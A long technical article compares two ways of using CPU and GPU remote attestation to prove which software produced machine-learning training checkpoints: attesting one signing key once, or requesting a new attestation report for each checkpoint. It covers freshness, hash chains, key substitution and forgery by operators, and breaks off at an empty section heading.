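# Attesting a Signing Key Once or Requesting a New Attestation Report for Each Checkpoint

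## What attestation reports and signing keys prove about a checkpoint

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a machine-learning model part-way through training. The training program writes one to disk at intervals so that a crash loses only the work done since the last one. Each checkpoint contains the weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and usually whatever else the program needs to resume from that point. The last checkpoint, or an earlier one that scored better, becomes the model people use. On ordinary storage, nothing in a checkpoint file shows which program wrote it or whether somebody has altered it since.

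Remote attestation lets a computer give a distant party signed evidence of the software it runs. A training job can use it for checkpoints in two ways. The job can have the hardware attest a signing key once and then sign every checkpoint with that key, or it can request a new attestation report for each checkpoint.

Either way, the hardware handles a digest of the checkpoint, not the checkpoint itself, which may run to hundreds of gigabytes. A cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a short string, 32 bytes for SHA-256, and nobody knows how to construct a second file with the same string. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a system for running a model on private inputs. The system hashes the weights once at startup and reuses the digest in every later statement, so a verifier who compares it with the expected digest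 knows that all those statements concern one exact model.

A digest identifies a file but doesn't show its origin, since anyone can hash any file. A signature over the digest can show who signed it. *Sentry* (2025) describes a system that hashes and signs a checkpoint while the weights are still in GPU memory, and uses Sigstore, an open-source signing project, to tie the signature to an identity. The verifier still needs evidence from the hardware to determine what software was running when the checkpoint was signed.

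### How a guest obtains a report

Here, a guest is a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the processor encrypts so that the host (the server's own operating system and hypervisor, and whoever administers them) cannot read it. Intel sells this as TDX and AMD as SEV-SNP. Training inside a guest is practical on a single server. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured a TDX guest with eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs and found that training ran 10 to 13% slower than on the same machine with protection off. They work for a confidential computing company, and they measured only performance, assuming that the protection was secure. On such a machine, a verifier needs evidence from the CPU about the guest and separate evidence from the GPU. In the schemes compared here, only the CPU's evidence can carry a key or a checkpoint digest.

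An attestation report is a statement, signed by a key rooted in the hardware, of what software the guest started with. To get one on AMD, the guest sends the security firmware a request containing 64 bytes of its own choosing, called the report data. The firmware copies those bytes into the report and, according to AMD's specification, "does not interpret this data". It adds the firmware and microcode version numbers and the measurement, then signs the report. The measurement is a 384-bit hash of the guest's initial software, which the firmware calculated at launch. The host can also request a report about a guest, but the firmware then fills the report data with zeros. An administrator who wants a genuine report containing a digest he made up therefore has to get the guest's software to request it.

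Intel TDX produces a signed report in two steps. First, the TDX module, the trusted software layer that runs guests, creates a structure with the measurements and the guest's 64 bytes, and authenticates it with a secret that only that CPU can use. Only that machine can check this structure, so a separate component, usually a "quoting enclave" on the same platform, verifies it locally and signs a version that outsiders can check (Intel, 2025). Intel calls the signed version a quote.

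Intel also keeps more than one measurement, and someone building a checkpoint scheme has to know which one covers the training program. The build-time register, MRTD, covers the pages the host loads before the guest starts. Those typically hold a virtual BIOS, and most of the guest's code arrives later. For later code there are four run-time registers, which the guest extends by the rule

RTMR[i] ← SHA384(RTMR[i] ‖ x)

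where x is the hash of the next thing to record. The rule has no inverse, so software that loads later cannot erase an earlier entry. A verifier who compares only MRTD may have checked the BIOS and nothing of the training program. AMD's report has a single launch measurement and no run-time registers, so there the launched image must itself check whatever it loads.

The signature on an attestation report is useful as evidence because the guest never holds the signing key. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), an account of testing a Google model inside a protected machine, describes the root of trust: the manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, the chip derives a private key from them, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key. AMD also has a variant in which the key comes from an AMD service instead of the chip's own secrets,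 and the guest can specify which of the two keys signs the report (Linux kernel documentation, *The Definitive SEV Guest API Documentation*). Here, "platform attestation key" refers to any of these keys.

Checking a report takes four steps:

1. Verify the signature, then the certificates that link the platform attestation key to the vendor's root. For an Intel quote the verifier also needs current data on firmware versions, the identity of the quoting enclave and the lists of revoked certificates, as Intel's *Infrastructure Setup* sets out.
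2. Compare the firmware and microcode versions (the TCB version, for "trusted computing base") with a minimum, and reject anything older.
3. Compare the measurement with the value the approved software ought to give. This means little unless somebody can rebuild that software from source and get the identical hash. Otherwise, as Trask and colleagues point out, a user learns that the machine runs some fixed software without learning which.
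4. Recompute the expected report data and compare.

A passing report supports only the conclusion that a genuine processor with acceptable firmware started a guest with this software, and that something inside that guest supplied these 64 bytes. If the bytes are a checkpoint's digest, the report alone does not show that training produced the checkpoint. That inference depends entirely on the measured program. A program that hashes any file the host gives it and requests a report over the result will get genuine reports for checkpoints it never trained. The inference is also unreliable if the program gives someone access after launch. Trask and colleagues describe an enclave with a remote-login server left running, where an administrator logs in and changes the code after the signed hash has been sent.

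*Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (2026) describes EVOLVE, a system meant to reduce this dependence. EVOLVE routes a workload's memory writes and indirect calls through a monitor in the guest's virtual firmware. The monitor binds the workload's inputs and outputs to flags that record the execution, in one hardware-attested report. Most schemes have no such monitor and require the verifier to read the training code.

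### Two places to put the hardware's signature

Both designs begin with the same record, the checkpoint statement. It holds a run identifier, the step number, the checkpoint's digest and the hash of the previous statement. This hash chains the statements, so nobody can remove one from the middle or reorder them without breaking every hash that follows.

In the attest-once design, the guest generates a key pair when it starts, puts the hash of the public key in the report data and requests one report. From then on it signs each checkpoint statement with the private key, which it keeps in its protected memory:

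Report(measurement, H(public key)) plus Sign(statement)

The key pair is the attested key. A verifier checks the report once, concludes that the private key belongs to the approved software, and after that checks ordinary signatures. Trask and colleagues use the same construction to ensure that a user's encrypted connection ends inside the measured software. Their enclave makes a temporary key pair at boot and embeds the public key in the report. *Training Witnesses* (2026) applies a similar construction to training. Its verifier first checks how a published program derived a session key, then rejects a final checkpoint whose attestation does not trace back to that key.

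The report-per-checkpoint design has no signing key in the guest. The guest hashes each statement, places the hash in the report data and requests a new report:

Report(measurement, H(statement))

A guest that trains a model for 30 days and saves a checkpoint every 30 minutes produces 1,440 checkpoints. The attest-once design needs one report and 1,440 signatures. The report-per-checkpoint design needs 1,440 reports, and the obvious objection to it is the extra time, since a report takes longer to obtain than a signature.

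The location of the signing key is a better reason to hesitate between the two methods. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334; Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023) is the Internet standards body's reference document on attestation. It requires the component that signs evidence to be isolated from the component the evidence describes, so that the described component "cannot forge Evidence about itself". The platform attestation key meets this requirement, but the attested key does not, because it sits in the same memory as the training program. An intruder who reads that memory can copy the key and sign statements elsewhere, long after the guest has shut down. If the job requests a new report for each checkpoint, an intruder in the guest can also obtain false reports, but only while the guest runs and only by asking the hardware each time.

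### When a report was made

The signature on a report does not establish when the report was made, and neither AMD's nor Intel's list of report fields includes a time. A verifier often needs freshness, meaning evidence that a report is recent, or at least that it was made after some known moment. Birkholz and colleagues describe three ways to get this evidence.

If the signer has a trusted clock, it can include a timestamp, which the verifier subtracts from the current time to find the signature's age. This is the simplest method, but it is often unavailable because in many protected environments the only clock is outside the environment and controlled by the host. A guest can include the host's time in its report data, which the hardware then signs, but the signature doesn't prove that the time is correct.

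A verifier can use a nonce to check that a report is recent. It sends the guest an unpredictable value, the guest includes that value in the report data, and the verifier then knows that the hardware signed the report after the value existed. In the designs above, the guest would hash the nonce together with the public key or the statement, and a SHA-512 hash fills the 64 bytes exactly. The practitioners' guide *Binding* notes that without a nonce, yesterday's quote is indistinguishable from one made right now. Replaying a report over the digest of checkpoint 700 is harmless, because it supports the same conclusion about checkpoint 700 as it did the first time. But presenting the old report as proof that the guest is still running is fraudulent.

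The third method replaces the individual nonce with an epoch identifier, a value that a distributor periodically sends to both guests and verifiers. Each guest's evidence includes the latest identifier the guest has received. Verifiers keep no record of individual guests, and only the distributor needs a clock. But the scheme depends on the network that carries the identifiers. Birkholz and colleagues warn that an attacker who delays the identifiers can get a verifier to accept evidence from a past epoch as current, even if an intruder has since compromised the machine. A transport that detects dropped or reordered messages does not prevent such delays.

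All three methods date the signature, and the facts under the signature may be much older. Birkholz and colleagues give the case of values that a device generates at boot and stores until it has a network connection and a nonce. If the signer can be trusted to state how long it has held a value, the verifier can allow for the wait:

(time of checking − time the nonce went out) + (time of signing − time the value arose) < threshold

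The first bracket uses only the verifier's clock and the second only the guest's, so the two clocks don't have to agree. Suppose an auditor sends a nonce and checks the resulting report two seconds later, and the guest reports that it computed the checkpoint digest 20 minutes before signing. The digest is then about 20 minutes old, if the guest's software is honest and its clock measures elapsed time correctly.

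AMD's firmware calculates the measurement when the guest launches. In a month-long job, a report from day 20 therefore carries the same measurement as one from day 1, even if someone broke into the running guest on day 12. The later report does contain some new information, notably the current firmware version, but requesting a report for each of the 1,440 checkpoints does not trigger new inspections of the training program.

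A nonce or an epoch identifier also gives only an earliest possible time for the report. To establish a latest possible time, someone must have seen the report and recorded it. A transparency log is a public, append-only record that shows an entry existed by a certain time. If a job posts its statements to such a log as it runs, the log is evidence that nobody wrote them afterwards, provided the log's operator is honest or enough people watch the log to catch any dishonesty.

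### Who does the checking

Three verifiers have to make use of this evidence, and they stand in very different positions.

The first is the job itself after a restart. The new guest finds a checkpoint on storage that the host controls and must decide whether to load it. The checkpoint could be forged, or the host could roll back the job by supplying a genuine checkpoint from day 10, with a genuine signature or report, and so discard everything since. The chain of hashes shows what came before that checkpoint but cannot show that a later one exists. If the operator planned the restart, the new guest can send the old one a nonce before it shuts down and ask for its latest statement. After a crash, the old guest can't answer, so the new guest depends on a nonce that someone sent earlier in the run or on an outside record of the last step.

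An auditor's task is easiest while the job is running, because he can send a nonce on any of the 30 days and demand a report that binds it to the newest checkpoint statement. In the attest-once design, he could accept a signature over the nonce instead. Unlike a new report, the signature wouldn't show that the guest is still running, only that somebody still holds the key.

A user of the finished model may check its checkpoint years later, with a file of statements and either one report or 1,440. The user can no longer send a nonce to the guest, because the processor destroyed the guest's memory-encryption key when the guest stopped. The server may also have been scrapped. A nonce from the time of the run is useful only if the user trusts someone's record of when it was sent. The same is true of an epoch identifier, which need not encode a time. Intruders will also have had those years to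 recover a signing key that the job failed to destroy.

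## Attesting one key and signing every checkpoint with it

In the attest-once design, the signatures' value as evidence depends on how the guest made the signing key and what the training program does with it.

### What the guest does

Before training begins, the approved program generates a key pair inside the guest. It needs random numbers that the host can't predict, because a host that reproduced them could compute the private key. The program should use the processor's random-number instructions instead of relying on a source the hypervisor supplies.

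The private key then has to stay in the guest's memory. Thijsman, Sebrechts and colleagues (2026) warn in *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* that memory encryption doesn't protect anything written to disk. Their system, which lets organisations that distrust each other combine code and data in one guest, keeps its signing key in a file system that exists only in memory. A training program can easily expose the key because it saves its state to disk every half hour. If the checkpointing tool copies the process's entire memory, the first checkpoint carries the private key out of the guest.

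Next, the guest hashes the public key and puts the hash in the report data. A 32-byte hash leaves half the field free, and 2cVM fills the other half with a hash of the verifier's nonce:

report data = SHA-256(nonce) ‖ SHA-256(public key)

Software can encode the same public key in several ways, and each encoding gives a different hash. The scheme has to specify one encoding, or a verifier that uses a different one will reject a genuine key.

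The guest requests the report and publishes it before the first checkpoint. It also publishes the certificates that a verifier needs to check the hardware's signature, and the public key, since the report contains only the key's hash.

At each checkpoint the program hashes the weights, fills in a checkpoint statement and signs it. If S[k] is the statement for checkpoint k and D[k] is the digest of its weights, then

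S[k] = (run identifier, step number, D[k], H(S[k−1]))

and the signature covers the whole of S[k]. The first statement has no predecessor, so a builder can put the hash of the report in that field and start the chain from the hardware's evidence.

The program should compute D[k] from the weights in protected memory, before it writes them out. If it writes the file first and then reads it back to hash it, the host could swap the file in between, and the program would then sign the digest of something it never trained. Large jobs usually split a checkpoint into many files, in which case D[k] can be the hash of a list of the files' names and digests.

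Finally, the program stores the statement and signature with the weights. A second copy outside the operator's control is worth keeping, because whoever administers the storage can delete all three.

### How a verifier checks one checkpoint

A verifier who has the weights, the statement, the signature, the public key and the report proceeds in this order:

1. Check the report's signature and certificates, the firmware versions and the measurement.
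2. Hash the public key in the agreed encoding and compare the result with the report data.
3. Verify the signature on the statement with that same public key.
4. Hash the weights and compare the result with the digest in the statement.
5. Check the run identifier and step number, then follow the hashes back through the earlier statements to the first.

Each further checkpoint in the run needs only a signature check, a hash of its weights and a comparison with the statement before it.

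A careless verifier can omit the comparison between the public key and the report data without noticing, because every other check still passes. *Key Attestation for Entity Attestation Tokens (EAT)* (Reddy, Tschofenig and colleagues, 2026) calls the attack that exploits this omission a key substitution attack. The paper is an Internet-Draft, so it may still change, and it deals with certificates for web servers and similar machines. In the attack, someone generates a key, K_bad, outside any protected environment and uses it to sign a certificate request. The attacker then attaches genuine attestation evidence about a different key, K_good, which is held in protected hardware. The request's signature and the evidence are both valid, even though they involve different keys.

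The same trick works on checkpoints. An operator could run the approved training program for ten minutes to get a genuine report over K_good. He could then generate K_bad on a laptop, use it to sign statements about weights he trained somewhere else, and hand over the report, the statements and K_bad's public key. A verifier who checks the report and then checks the signatures with the supplied key will accept all of it.

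Reddy and colleagues prevent the attack by placing the public key itself in the signed evidence and requiring the verifier to compare it with the key that verified the request. The comparison uses the keys' mathematical parameters, so it works even if the two keys are encoded differently. The 64-byte report data can hold some public keys but not others, so most schemes use a hash of the key and must agree on the encoding in advance.

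### What the conclusion rests on

Once all these checks have passed, the verifier wants to conclude that the approved program produced the checkpoint. That inference has four premises:

1. The report is genuine, and its report data contains the hash of this public key.
2. The measured code generated the key pair inside the guest and never exports the private key.
3. The measured code signs a digest only if it computed that digest itself, from weights it was training.
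4. Nobody had stolen the private key before the program made this signature.

The report directly supports only the premise that it is genuine and covers this key. Its measurement helps support the two premises about the code's behaviour by identifying the code the guest started with, but someone still has to read the source code to learn what it does with the key and what it will sign.

The measurement also has to cover the code that somebody read. Thijsman and colleagues describe four levels of attestation for a guest: the processor, the firmware, the operating system's kernel, and the remaining software, including the application. They write that basic deployments mostly cover the processor and the firmware. The program that makes the signing key belongs to the fourth level. Their prototype collects evidence only from the CPU, but some operating systems record their upper layers in a virtual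 TPM, a software version of the chip that stores measurements on ordinary computers. The prototype would not attest the fourth level correctly on those systems, so a verifier who had read the source code would still have no evidence that the guest ran it.

Reddy and colleagues object to schemes that hash a public key together with a description of how well the environment protects it, and then pass the hash to an existing attestation interface as a challenge. Their objection applies to the whole attest-once construction, because the report data field of a CPU report takes this kind of challenge. They argue that a process inside the protected environment could act as a proxy for an outsider by forwarding a hash of claims that the outsider made up, which the hardware would sign. Their solution is to have the attestation key sign the claims about the subject key directly, with attributes that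 record, for instance, whether software can extract the private key.

AMD's firmware can't do that for a key generated in a guest, because it has no information about the guest's keys. Anyone building on current CPU reports therefore has to address the objection in the code. The program must give callers no way to supply a public key, and a reviewer must confirm this. The objection is correct about what the hardware alone can establish, but it isn't a reason to abandon the design when the measured program is small enough to read.

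The premise about digests can fail in more ordinary ways. If the developers put signing in a helper process that signs any digest it receives on a local port, any other process in the guest can get a valid signature for weights that came from elsewhere. A similar problem can occur when a run resumes. If the program loads a checkpoint from the host's storage without verifying it, trains for one step and signs the result, the signature is valid but the weights may be mostly someone else's. The program should verify any checkpoint it loads and include its digest in the next statement it signs.

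Neither the report nor the source code can prove that nobody stole the key. A report describes the guest at one moment, and someone can steal the key at any time afterwards. Reddy and colleagues say that their mechanism doesn't guarantee that a key stays protected or that the platform stays in the same state after attestation. Thijsman and colleagues mention TEE.fail, a physical attack in which a device on the memory bus can recover private keys while a guest signs with them. AMD's attestation signing happens in a separate chip, and the attack doesn't break it.

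### Advantages of a single key

Provided the premises hold, two statements with valid signatures under the same attested key come from the same boot of the same guest. A measurement can't establish this, because an operator can start several guests from one image and they will all have the same measurement. He might run the approved program twice, once on the agreed data and once on something else, and try to present the early checkpoints of one run and the late checkpoints of the other as a single run. The two guests generated different keys, so a verifier can detect the splice by checking which key signed each checkpoint.

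When a job crashes and restarts, the new guest has a new key and needs a new report, so a run with nine restarts has ten keys and ten reports. To link the statements across a restart, the new guest verifies the last statement it can find from the old guest and puts that statement's hash in its own first statement. A job that spans many servers has a guest on each one, so it may have many keys at once. One guest can collect the file digests from the others and sign for the whole job, but its code then has to authenticate the other guests before accepting their digests. The signing program also no longer computes every digest itself, so the verifier has to extend the premises about the code to all the guests involved.

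The other advantage is that a signature can cover a statement of any length. In 2cVM, one signature from the signing key covers an entire policy document. A builder can likewise sign a checkpoint statement that includes the learning rate, the digests of the data files read since the last checkpoint, or the score on a test set. A report has only a 64-byte field for such data. The field can hold the hash of a longer document, but a nonce has to share the space, and the verifier needs the separate document to interpret the hash. A signed statement is also easier to handle because it works with the formats and tools that developers already use for signed software.

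### What the chain of hashes can and cannot expose

Suppose someone removes statement 700 from the run with 1,440 checkpoints. Statement 701 still contains H(S[700]), so a verifier who compares that value with the hash of statement 699 finds a mismatch. Swapping statements 700 and 701 also causes a mismatch. The operator can't fix this by editing statement 701, because the edit would invalidate its signature and he doesn't have the key to sign it again.

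The verifier needs the neighbouring statements to notice any of this. The final statement is enough to verify the final checkpoint, but it contains nothing about the run's history beyond one hash. A verifier who has all 1,440 statements can check the history without the earlier weights, which operators often delete to save space. A complete chain shows that the program signed the statements in that order, but not that the weights behind each one still exist.

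The published hash chain doesn't show whether the operator has withheld checkpoints from the end. If he publishes statements 1 to 1,200 and withholds the last 240, every hash still matches, because each statement commits only to what came before it. At one checkpoint every half hour, those 240 statements cover five days of training, enough time to train the model further on data that he had agreed not to use.

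A builder can reduce this problem by having the program include the planned number of steps in its first statement and sign a closing statement when it finishes. The verifier can then see that a chain without a closing statement is unfinished, but can't tell why, because a host can stop a guest at any moment and a crash leaves the same unfinished chain as deliberate withholding. To find out whether later statements exist, the verifier needs a source outside the chain, such as a transparency log to which the job posted its statements as it ran.

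Teams sometimes abandon the last part of a run because the model has become unstable and resume from an earlier checkpoint, so the builder also has to decide how the chain handles this. If the program restarts the chain from that checkpoint too, two statements will name the same predecessor, and the operator can show whichever branch he prefers. It is better to keep the chain in the order of signing. The statement after 900 might then record a return to step 45,000, and the verifier would see that the step number fell but the sequence is unbroken.

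### Systems that sign with an attested key

Few of the systems that use this construction were built for checkpoints, but they show how the choices above work out in practice.

In 2cVM, the organisations first agree on a commitment manifest, which lists the participants, their programs and data, and who may receive which output. One participant sends it to the attestation agent, a program in the guest. The agent stores the manifest and rejects any later replacement, so changing it requires a full reset. Each participant then sends the agent its own nonce. The agent generates a signing key pair on the first request and reuses it for later ones. It obtains a hardware report over the nonce and the public key, signs the manifest, and returns the report, the signed manifest and the public key. The participant checks the report against AMD's certificates, the expected measurements and its own nonce,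 verifies the signature on the manifest, and only then uploads its data.

Two features of this protocol are useful for a training job. First, one guest key can have several reports, each with a different verifier's nonce, so no participant has to trust a nonce that another one chose. Each extra report takes only a few milliseconds. Second, the agent signs its policy before the work begins. A training program could likewise sign the run's settings and the digests of its datasets before it starts, and an auditor could then compare these with the later statements. But 2cVM is a proof of concept that nobody has formally audited, and it doesn't verify the identity of whoever submits data.

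*Enabling Extended SGX Enclaves inside Confidential Virtual Machines* (Kariuki, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes TEEVISOR, a system that puts the attested key in a better-protected place. TEEVISOR runs a security monitor inside an AMD guest. AMD divides a guest into four privilege levels, and the processor enforces separate memory permissions for each. The monitor runs at the most privileged level, small protected compartments called enclaves run below it, and the guest's operating system runs below the enclaves.

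The monitor generates a new key pair at every boot. A special enclave then fetches a nonce from a key broker, which is a server that releases secrets to machines it has verified. The enclave requests a hardware report whose report data is

hash(monitor's public key, nonce, enclave's measurement)

The broker checks the report, registers the monitor's public key and returns secrets encrypted with it. The boot image contains the broker's public key, which the monitor uses to check that the reply came from the right server. From then on, the broker accepts reports that the monitor signs with its private key, including those about application enclaves.

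This layout solves part of the isolation problem behind Birkholz and colleagues' rule, that the signing key shares memory with the program it vouches for. In TEEVISOR, an intruder who takes over the guest's operating system still can't read the monitor's memory. A reviewer also has less code to read than a whole operating system, since the monitor is an existing open-source monitor with about 11,500 lines added. But the monitor only signs what an enclave gives it, so the enclave's code still has to compute the digest correctly. Kariuki and colleagues tested databases, web servers and cryptographic libraries, all on CPUs, so their results don't show that a GPU training job would fit inside such an enclave.

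For long-lived evidence such as checkpoints, 2cVM's report data layout is better than TEEVISOR's. TEEVISOR combines the key and the nonce in a single hash, so a verifier who doesn't know the nonce can't connect the report to the key. 2cVM splits the report data into two halves, and a user who finds the report years later can still check the half that contains the key, even if the nonce is lost.

The design closest to a training record comes from the company EQTY Lab. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), a study of how AI developers could prove claims about what they run on their chips, summarises the approach. Keys in the CPU and GPU sign a record of the software that the machine initially loads, and a session key signs any data or code that the job loads later. An auditor who receives detailed logs can compare them with the signatures to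 confirm what ran.

The session key in this approach signs training inputs and a checkpoint key signs the resulting checkpoints, but a job can use one key for both. If each checkpoint statement includes the digests of the data loaded since the previous checkpoint, the auditor has a signed record of which data preceded which weights. Petrie and Aarne also suggest having a program in the protected environment check the run against a rule and sign a certificate that the run complied, so that an outsider learns the result without seeing the logs or the model's details.

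Researchers sometimes find serious flaws in the CPU protections, and Petrie and Aarne think the software approach is probably not secure against a sophisticated actor with unrestricted physical access. They think it may be enough for domestic regulation, where a large effort to cheat would be hard to hide. They also note that the method can verify what a developer ran in the protected environment but can't stop the developer from running other software outside it. A complete and valid chain of checkpoint statements has the same limit, because it covers only the run that produced it.

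### Vendors' own layered keys

Chip vendors also attest a key once and sign many times with it in their own attestation systems. Kariuki and colleagues note that SGX enclaves are at the core of Intel's TDX attestation. The quoting enclave that signs TDX quotes generates its own signing key and puts a hash of the public half in the report data of a report about itself. This report is signed with a key that Intel has certified for that individual platform. The quoting enclave can then sign any number of quotes with its own key, without a new report for each one.

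NVIDIA has published few details about how its GPUs do this. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs the process for the H100 from patents, a white paper, open-source drivers and intercepted traffic between components. According to this reconstruction, NVIDIA burns a device identity key into fuses on each chip during manufacture, and only one security processor on the chip can read it. The GPU signs attestation reports with a separate attestation key, which it derives from a hierarchy of identities in the silicon. Gu and colleagues found conflicting accounts of which of two processors performs attestation, but both are inside the trusted part of the GPU.

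Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture divides the evidence into a platform token and a guest token. The platform token describes the platform and contains a hash of a separate public key. The matching private key signs the guest token, which describes the guest and carries the guest's 64-byte challenge. Reddy and colleagues propose a similar split for general use, in which a platform token attests a key used only to sign statements about other keys. The software that attests keys can then run with fewer privileges than the software that attests the platform. The verifier must find its nonce in both tokens, which prevents an attacker from pairing a new token with an old one.

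On an Intel machine, a verifier follows a chain from Intel's root certificate through the platform's certified key, the quoting enclave's key, and the attested key to the checkpoint statement. Each key is useful only if the code that controls it signs nothing it shouldn't. Intel is responsible for the quoting enclave's code, which millions of machines depend on. But the code that controls the attested key is the training team's own, and often nobody outside the team has read it.

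## Requesting a new report for each checkpoint

The report-per-checkpoint design removes the training team's key from that chain, because the hardware's signature on each report also signs a checkpoint statement. A verifier still relies on the training team's code to compute the digests correctly, but no longer relies on it to protect a private key.

*Kettle* (2026) describes a system that requests a new report for each software build. A measured guest takes source code at a particular commit, builds it and writes a provenance document. It then requests a report. The first 32 bytes of the report data are the document's SHA-256 digest, and the other 32 are a nonce from whoever asked for the build. A checkpoint scheme can use the same layout, with the checkpoint statement in place of the provenance document.

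### What the guest does at each checkpoint

The program hashes the weights while they are still in protected memory and fills in the statement S[k], as in the attest-once design. If the job needs GPU evidence, the program then requests the GPU's report and adds that report's hash to the statement, so that the CPU's signature also covers the GPU report. If the program only stored the CPU and GPU reports side by side, the operator could later replace the GPU report with a genuine one from another machine.

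The program then computes

report data = SHA-256(tag ‖ S[k]) ‖ nonce

The tag is a fixed label, such as "checkpoint", that stops anyone from passing off a report over one kind of record as a report over another. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* puts a similar label in every statement its protected environment signs, to identify the type of attestation. If no verifier has sent a nonce, the second half can hold zeros.

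On Linux, the guest writes the 64 bytes to a file called inblob and reads the finished report from another called outblob. The Linux kernel (2023) provides this interface for more than one vendor's hardware. On an AMD machine, the request must pass through the hypervisor to reach the security processor. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on the technology, explains that the guest encrypts the request with a key it shares with that processor, so the hypervisor can't read or modify it.

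The hypervisor can still block the guest's request for a report, which leaves the guest without evidence for that checkpoint. A guest with an attested key avoids this problem because it can sign a statement without the hypervisor's help. The builder has to decide whether the program stops training when a request is blocked or saves the checkpoint and tries again later.

The program should also check each report before continuing. According to AMD's *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2025), the host can set a flag that makes the firmware fill the signature field with zeros. A program that saves reports without checking them could run for a month and produce 1,440 unsigned ones.

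AMD's firmware usually signs reports with a key it derives from the chip's secrets and a TCB version. A firmware update can change that key, so a certificate saved on the first day may not verify a report from the twentieth day. One of the guest's calls returns certificates along with the report, but according to the Linux kernel documentation, the hypervisor supplies them. So the program should verify them up to AMD's root and then store them with the weights, the statement, the nonce and the reports.

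### How a verifier checks one checkpoint

A verifier who has these files proceeds as follows:

1. Verify the CPU report's signature, using the certificate for the TCB version named in that report.
2. Compare the measurement and the firmware versions with the accepted values. On AMD, also check the guest policy, which shows whether the guest allows debugging, and reject the report if it does.
3. Hash the tag and the statement, and compare the result and the nonce with the report data.
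4. Hash the weights and compare the result with the digest in the statement.
5. If the statement contains the hash of a GPU report, check that hash, then verify the GPU report through NVIDIA's certificates.
6. Check that the report comes from the same guest as the neighbouring reports, and follow the hashes back through the earlier statements.

The key substitution attack that Reddy and colleagues describe does not apply here, because the report contains the statement's hash directly and there is no public key to substitute. But forgetting to check the report data is an equally serious mistake, because the verifier will then accept any statement accompanied by a genuine report from any run of the approved program.

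The verifier has to repeat the full check for every report it relies on.

### What a forger needs

Guest memory holds no attested key to copy, so a forger must either control a running guest with the right measurement or have a platform attestation key taken from a genuine machine.

The guest that requests a report doesn't have to be the one that trained the model. Suppose the approved program has a bug that lets an attacker run his own code. Even a year after the job ended and the original guest was shut down, he can start the same image on another machine, exploit the bug and request a genuine report over a false statement.

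A report doesn't show where the machine is, either. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) points out that users can't tell from standard attestation whether a machine is in a data centre whose operator has little economic reason to tamper with it. The forger might therefore be working on a server in his own building, with physical access and plenty of time.

Requesting a new report for each checkpoint still makes forgery harder, because the forger needs the hardware for every false statement. How much harder depends on whether a verifier can distinguish the forger's guest from the original.

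### Telling two boots apart

Without an attested key, the verifier loses the easiest way to distinguish two guests that started from the same image. The hash chain doesn't fully replace it, because after a crash a new guest has to accept the old guest's last statement and continue its chain. An operator could use this recovery step to join the first half of one run to the second half of another.

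AMD's firmware generates a 256-bit report ID for each guest and includes it in all of that guest's reports. Software in the guest can't choose the ID. If the operator publishes the first report when training begins, a verifier can later detect a forger who starts the same image on another day, because the forger's reports will have a different ID.

Migration complicates this. A helper guest called a migration agent manages a guest's move to another machine, where the firmware generates a new report ID for the guest. The guest's report includes the ID of any attached agent, and AMD advises verifiers to check the agent's own report because the guest's security partly depends on the agent.

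On Intel TDX, the guest's software can put an identifier in a run-time register. Phala, a company that runs applications in confidential guests, does this on Google Cloud. Phala's fourth run-time register covers the application's configuration, its link to a key-management service and an instance ID. A builder who copies this should generate a new ID at every boot, because two boots of one instance will look the same if the software stores the ID on disk and reuses it.

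A program on any hardware can also generate a random value when it starts and include it in every statement. This exposes an operator who splices together two runs of the unmodified program, but someone who has taken over a guest can copy the value from an old statement. The run identifier may be even weaker, because the operator often chooses it.

### What can change between two reports from one guest

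The measurement is the same in every report, so a later report can add information about the machine only through its other fields.

| Hardware | Fixed while the guest stays on one machine | Can change |
|---|---|---|
| AMD SEV-SNP | Launch measurement, guest policy, report ID, TCB version at launch | Current, committed and reported TCB versions; active mitigations |
| Intel TDX | Build-time register (MRTD) | Four run-time registers |
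| NVIDIA GPU | Identity key in each chip | Firmware, protection mode, and which GPU the host has attached |

AMD lists four TCB versions because the host can replace the security firmware while guests are running. In AMD's example, a machine starts with firmware 1.51.1 and the host installs 1.51.21 provisionally. The current version changes at once, but the committed version doesn't change until the host decides to keep the update. Until then, the host can go back to 1.51.1, and the firmware won't sign with a key for the newer TCB version.

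The reported TCB version determines the key that signs the attestation report. The host can set the reported version lower than the current one, which gives verifiers time to fetch new certificates, but not higher. A verifier should check that the reported version meets its minimum, because old firmware can't derive the key for a newer version.

The TCB version at launch is just as important for a long job. Suppose AMD fixes a serious flaw on day 15 and the host installs the fix that evening. Reports from day 16 onward show the new version, but the guest has been running since day 1, and an attacker who used the flaw on day 10 may still control it. The launch field shows that the guest started on the old firmware, so the verifier can reject the run or ask for a restart.

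Version 5 of AMD's report adds a similar pair of fields. *AMD SEV-SNP* explains that one lists the vulnerability mitigations active when the guest launched, and the other lists those active when the firmware made the report. The January 2025 specification still defines version 3, so the verifier's software has to recognise the newer format. Google's library for AMD reports added the two fields in version 0.14.0, according to the release note reproduced in NewReleases' *github google/go-sev-guest v0.14.0*.

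Intel's run-time registers can record events inside the guest, provided that the guest's software writes them there. A training program could extend a register with the hash of each checkpoint statement:

RTMR[3] ← SHA384(RTMR[3] ‖ H(S[k]))

The quote for checkpoint 700 would then commit to all the statements the program had recorded since boot, in order. If the program had gone back to checkpoint 600 and produced a second branch, both branches would be in the register, and the operator could no longer show only the one he preferred. Even an intruder could only add entries. The registers reset at the next boot, so this doesn't replace the chain of statements.

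A new GPU report lets the verifier check the GPU's firmware and protection mode again, which is useful because the host can interfere with the GPU more easily than with the guest's memory. Gu and colleagues' threat model for NVIDIA's H100 includes a host that rewrites the GPU's firmware, detaches and reattaches the GPU, or assigns it to a different guest. They also found that a change to the protection mode takes effect only after the GPU resets. A reset would normally interrupt training, so the guest should request a new GPU report whenever it reconnects to a GPU, even if it doesn't request one for every checkpoint.

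### The digest as a one-sided nonce

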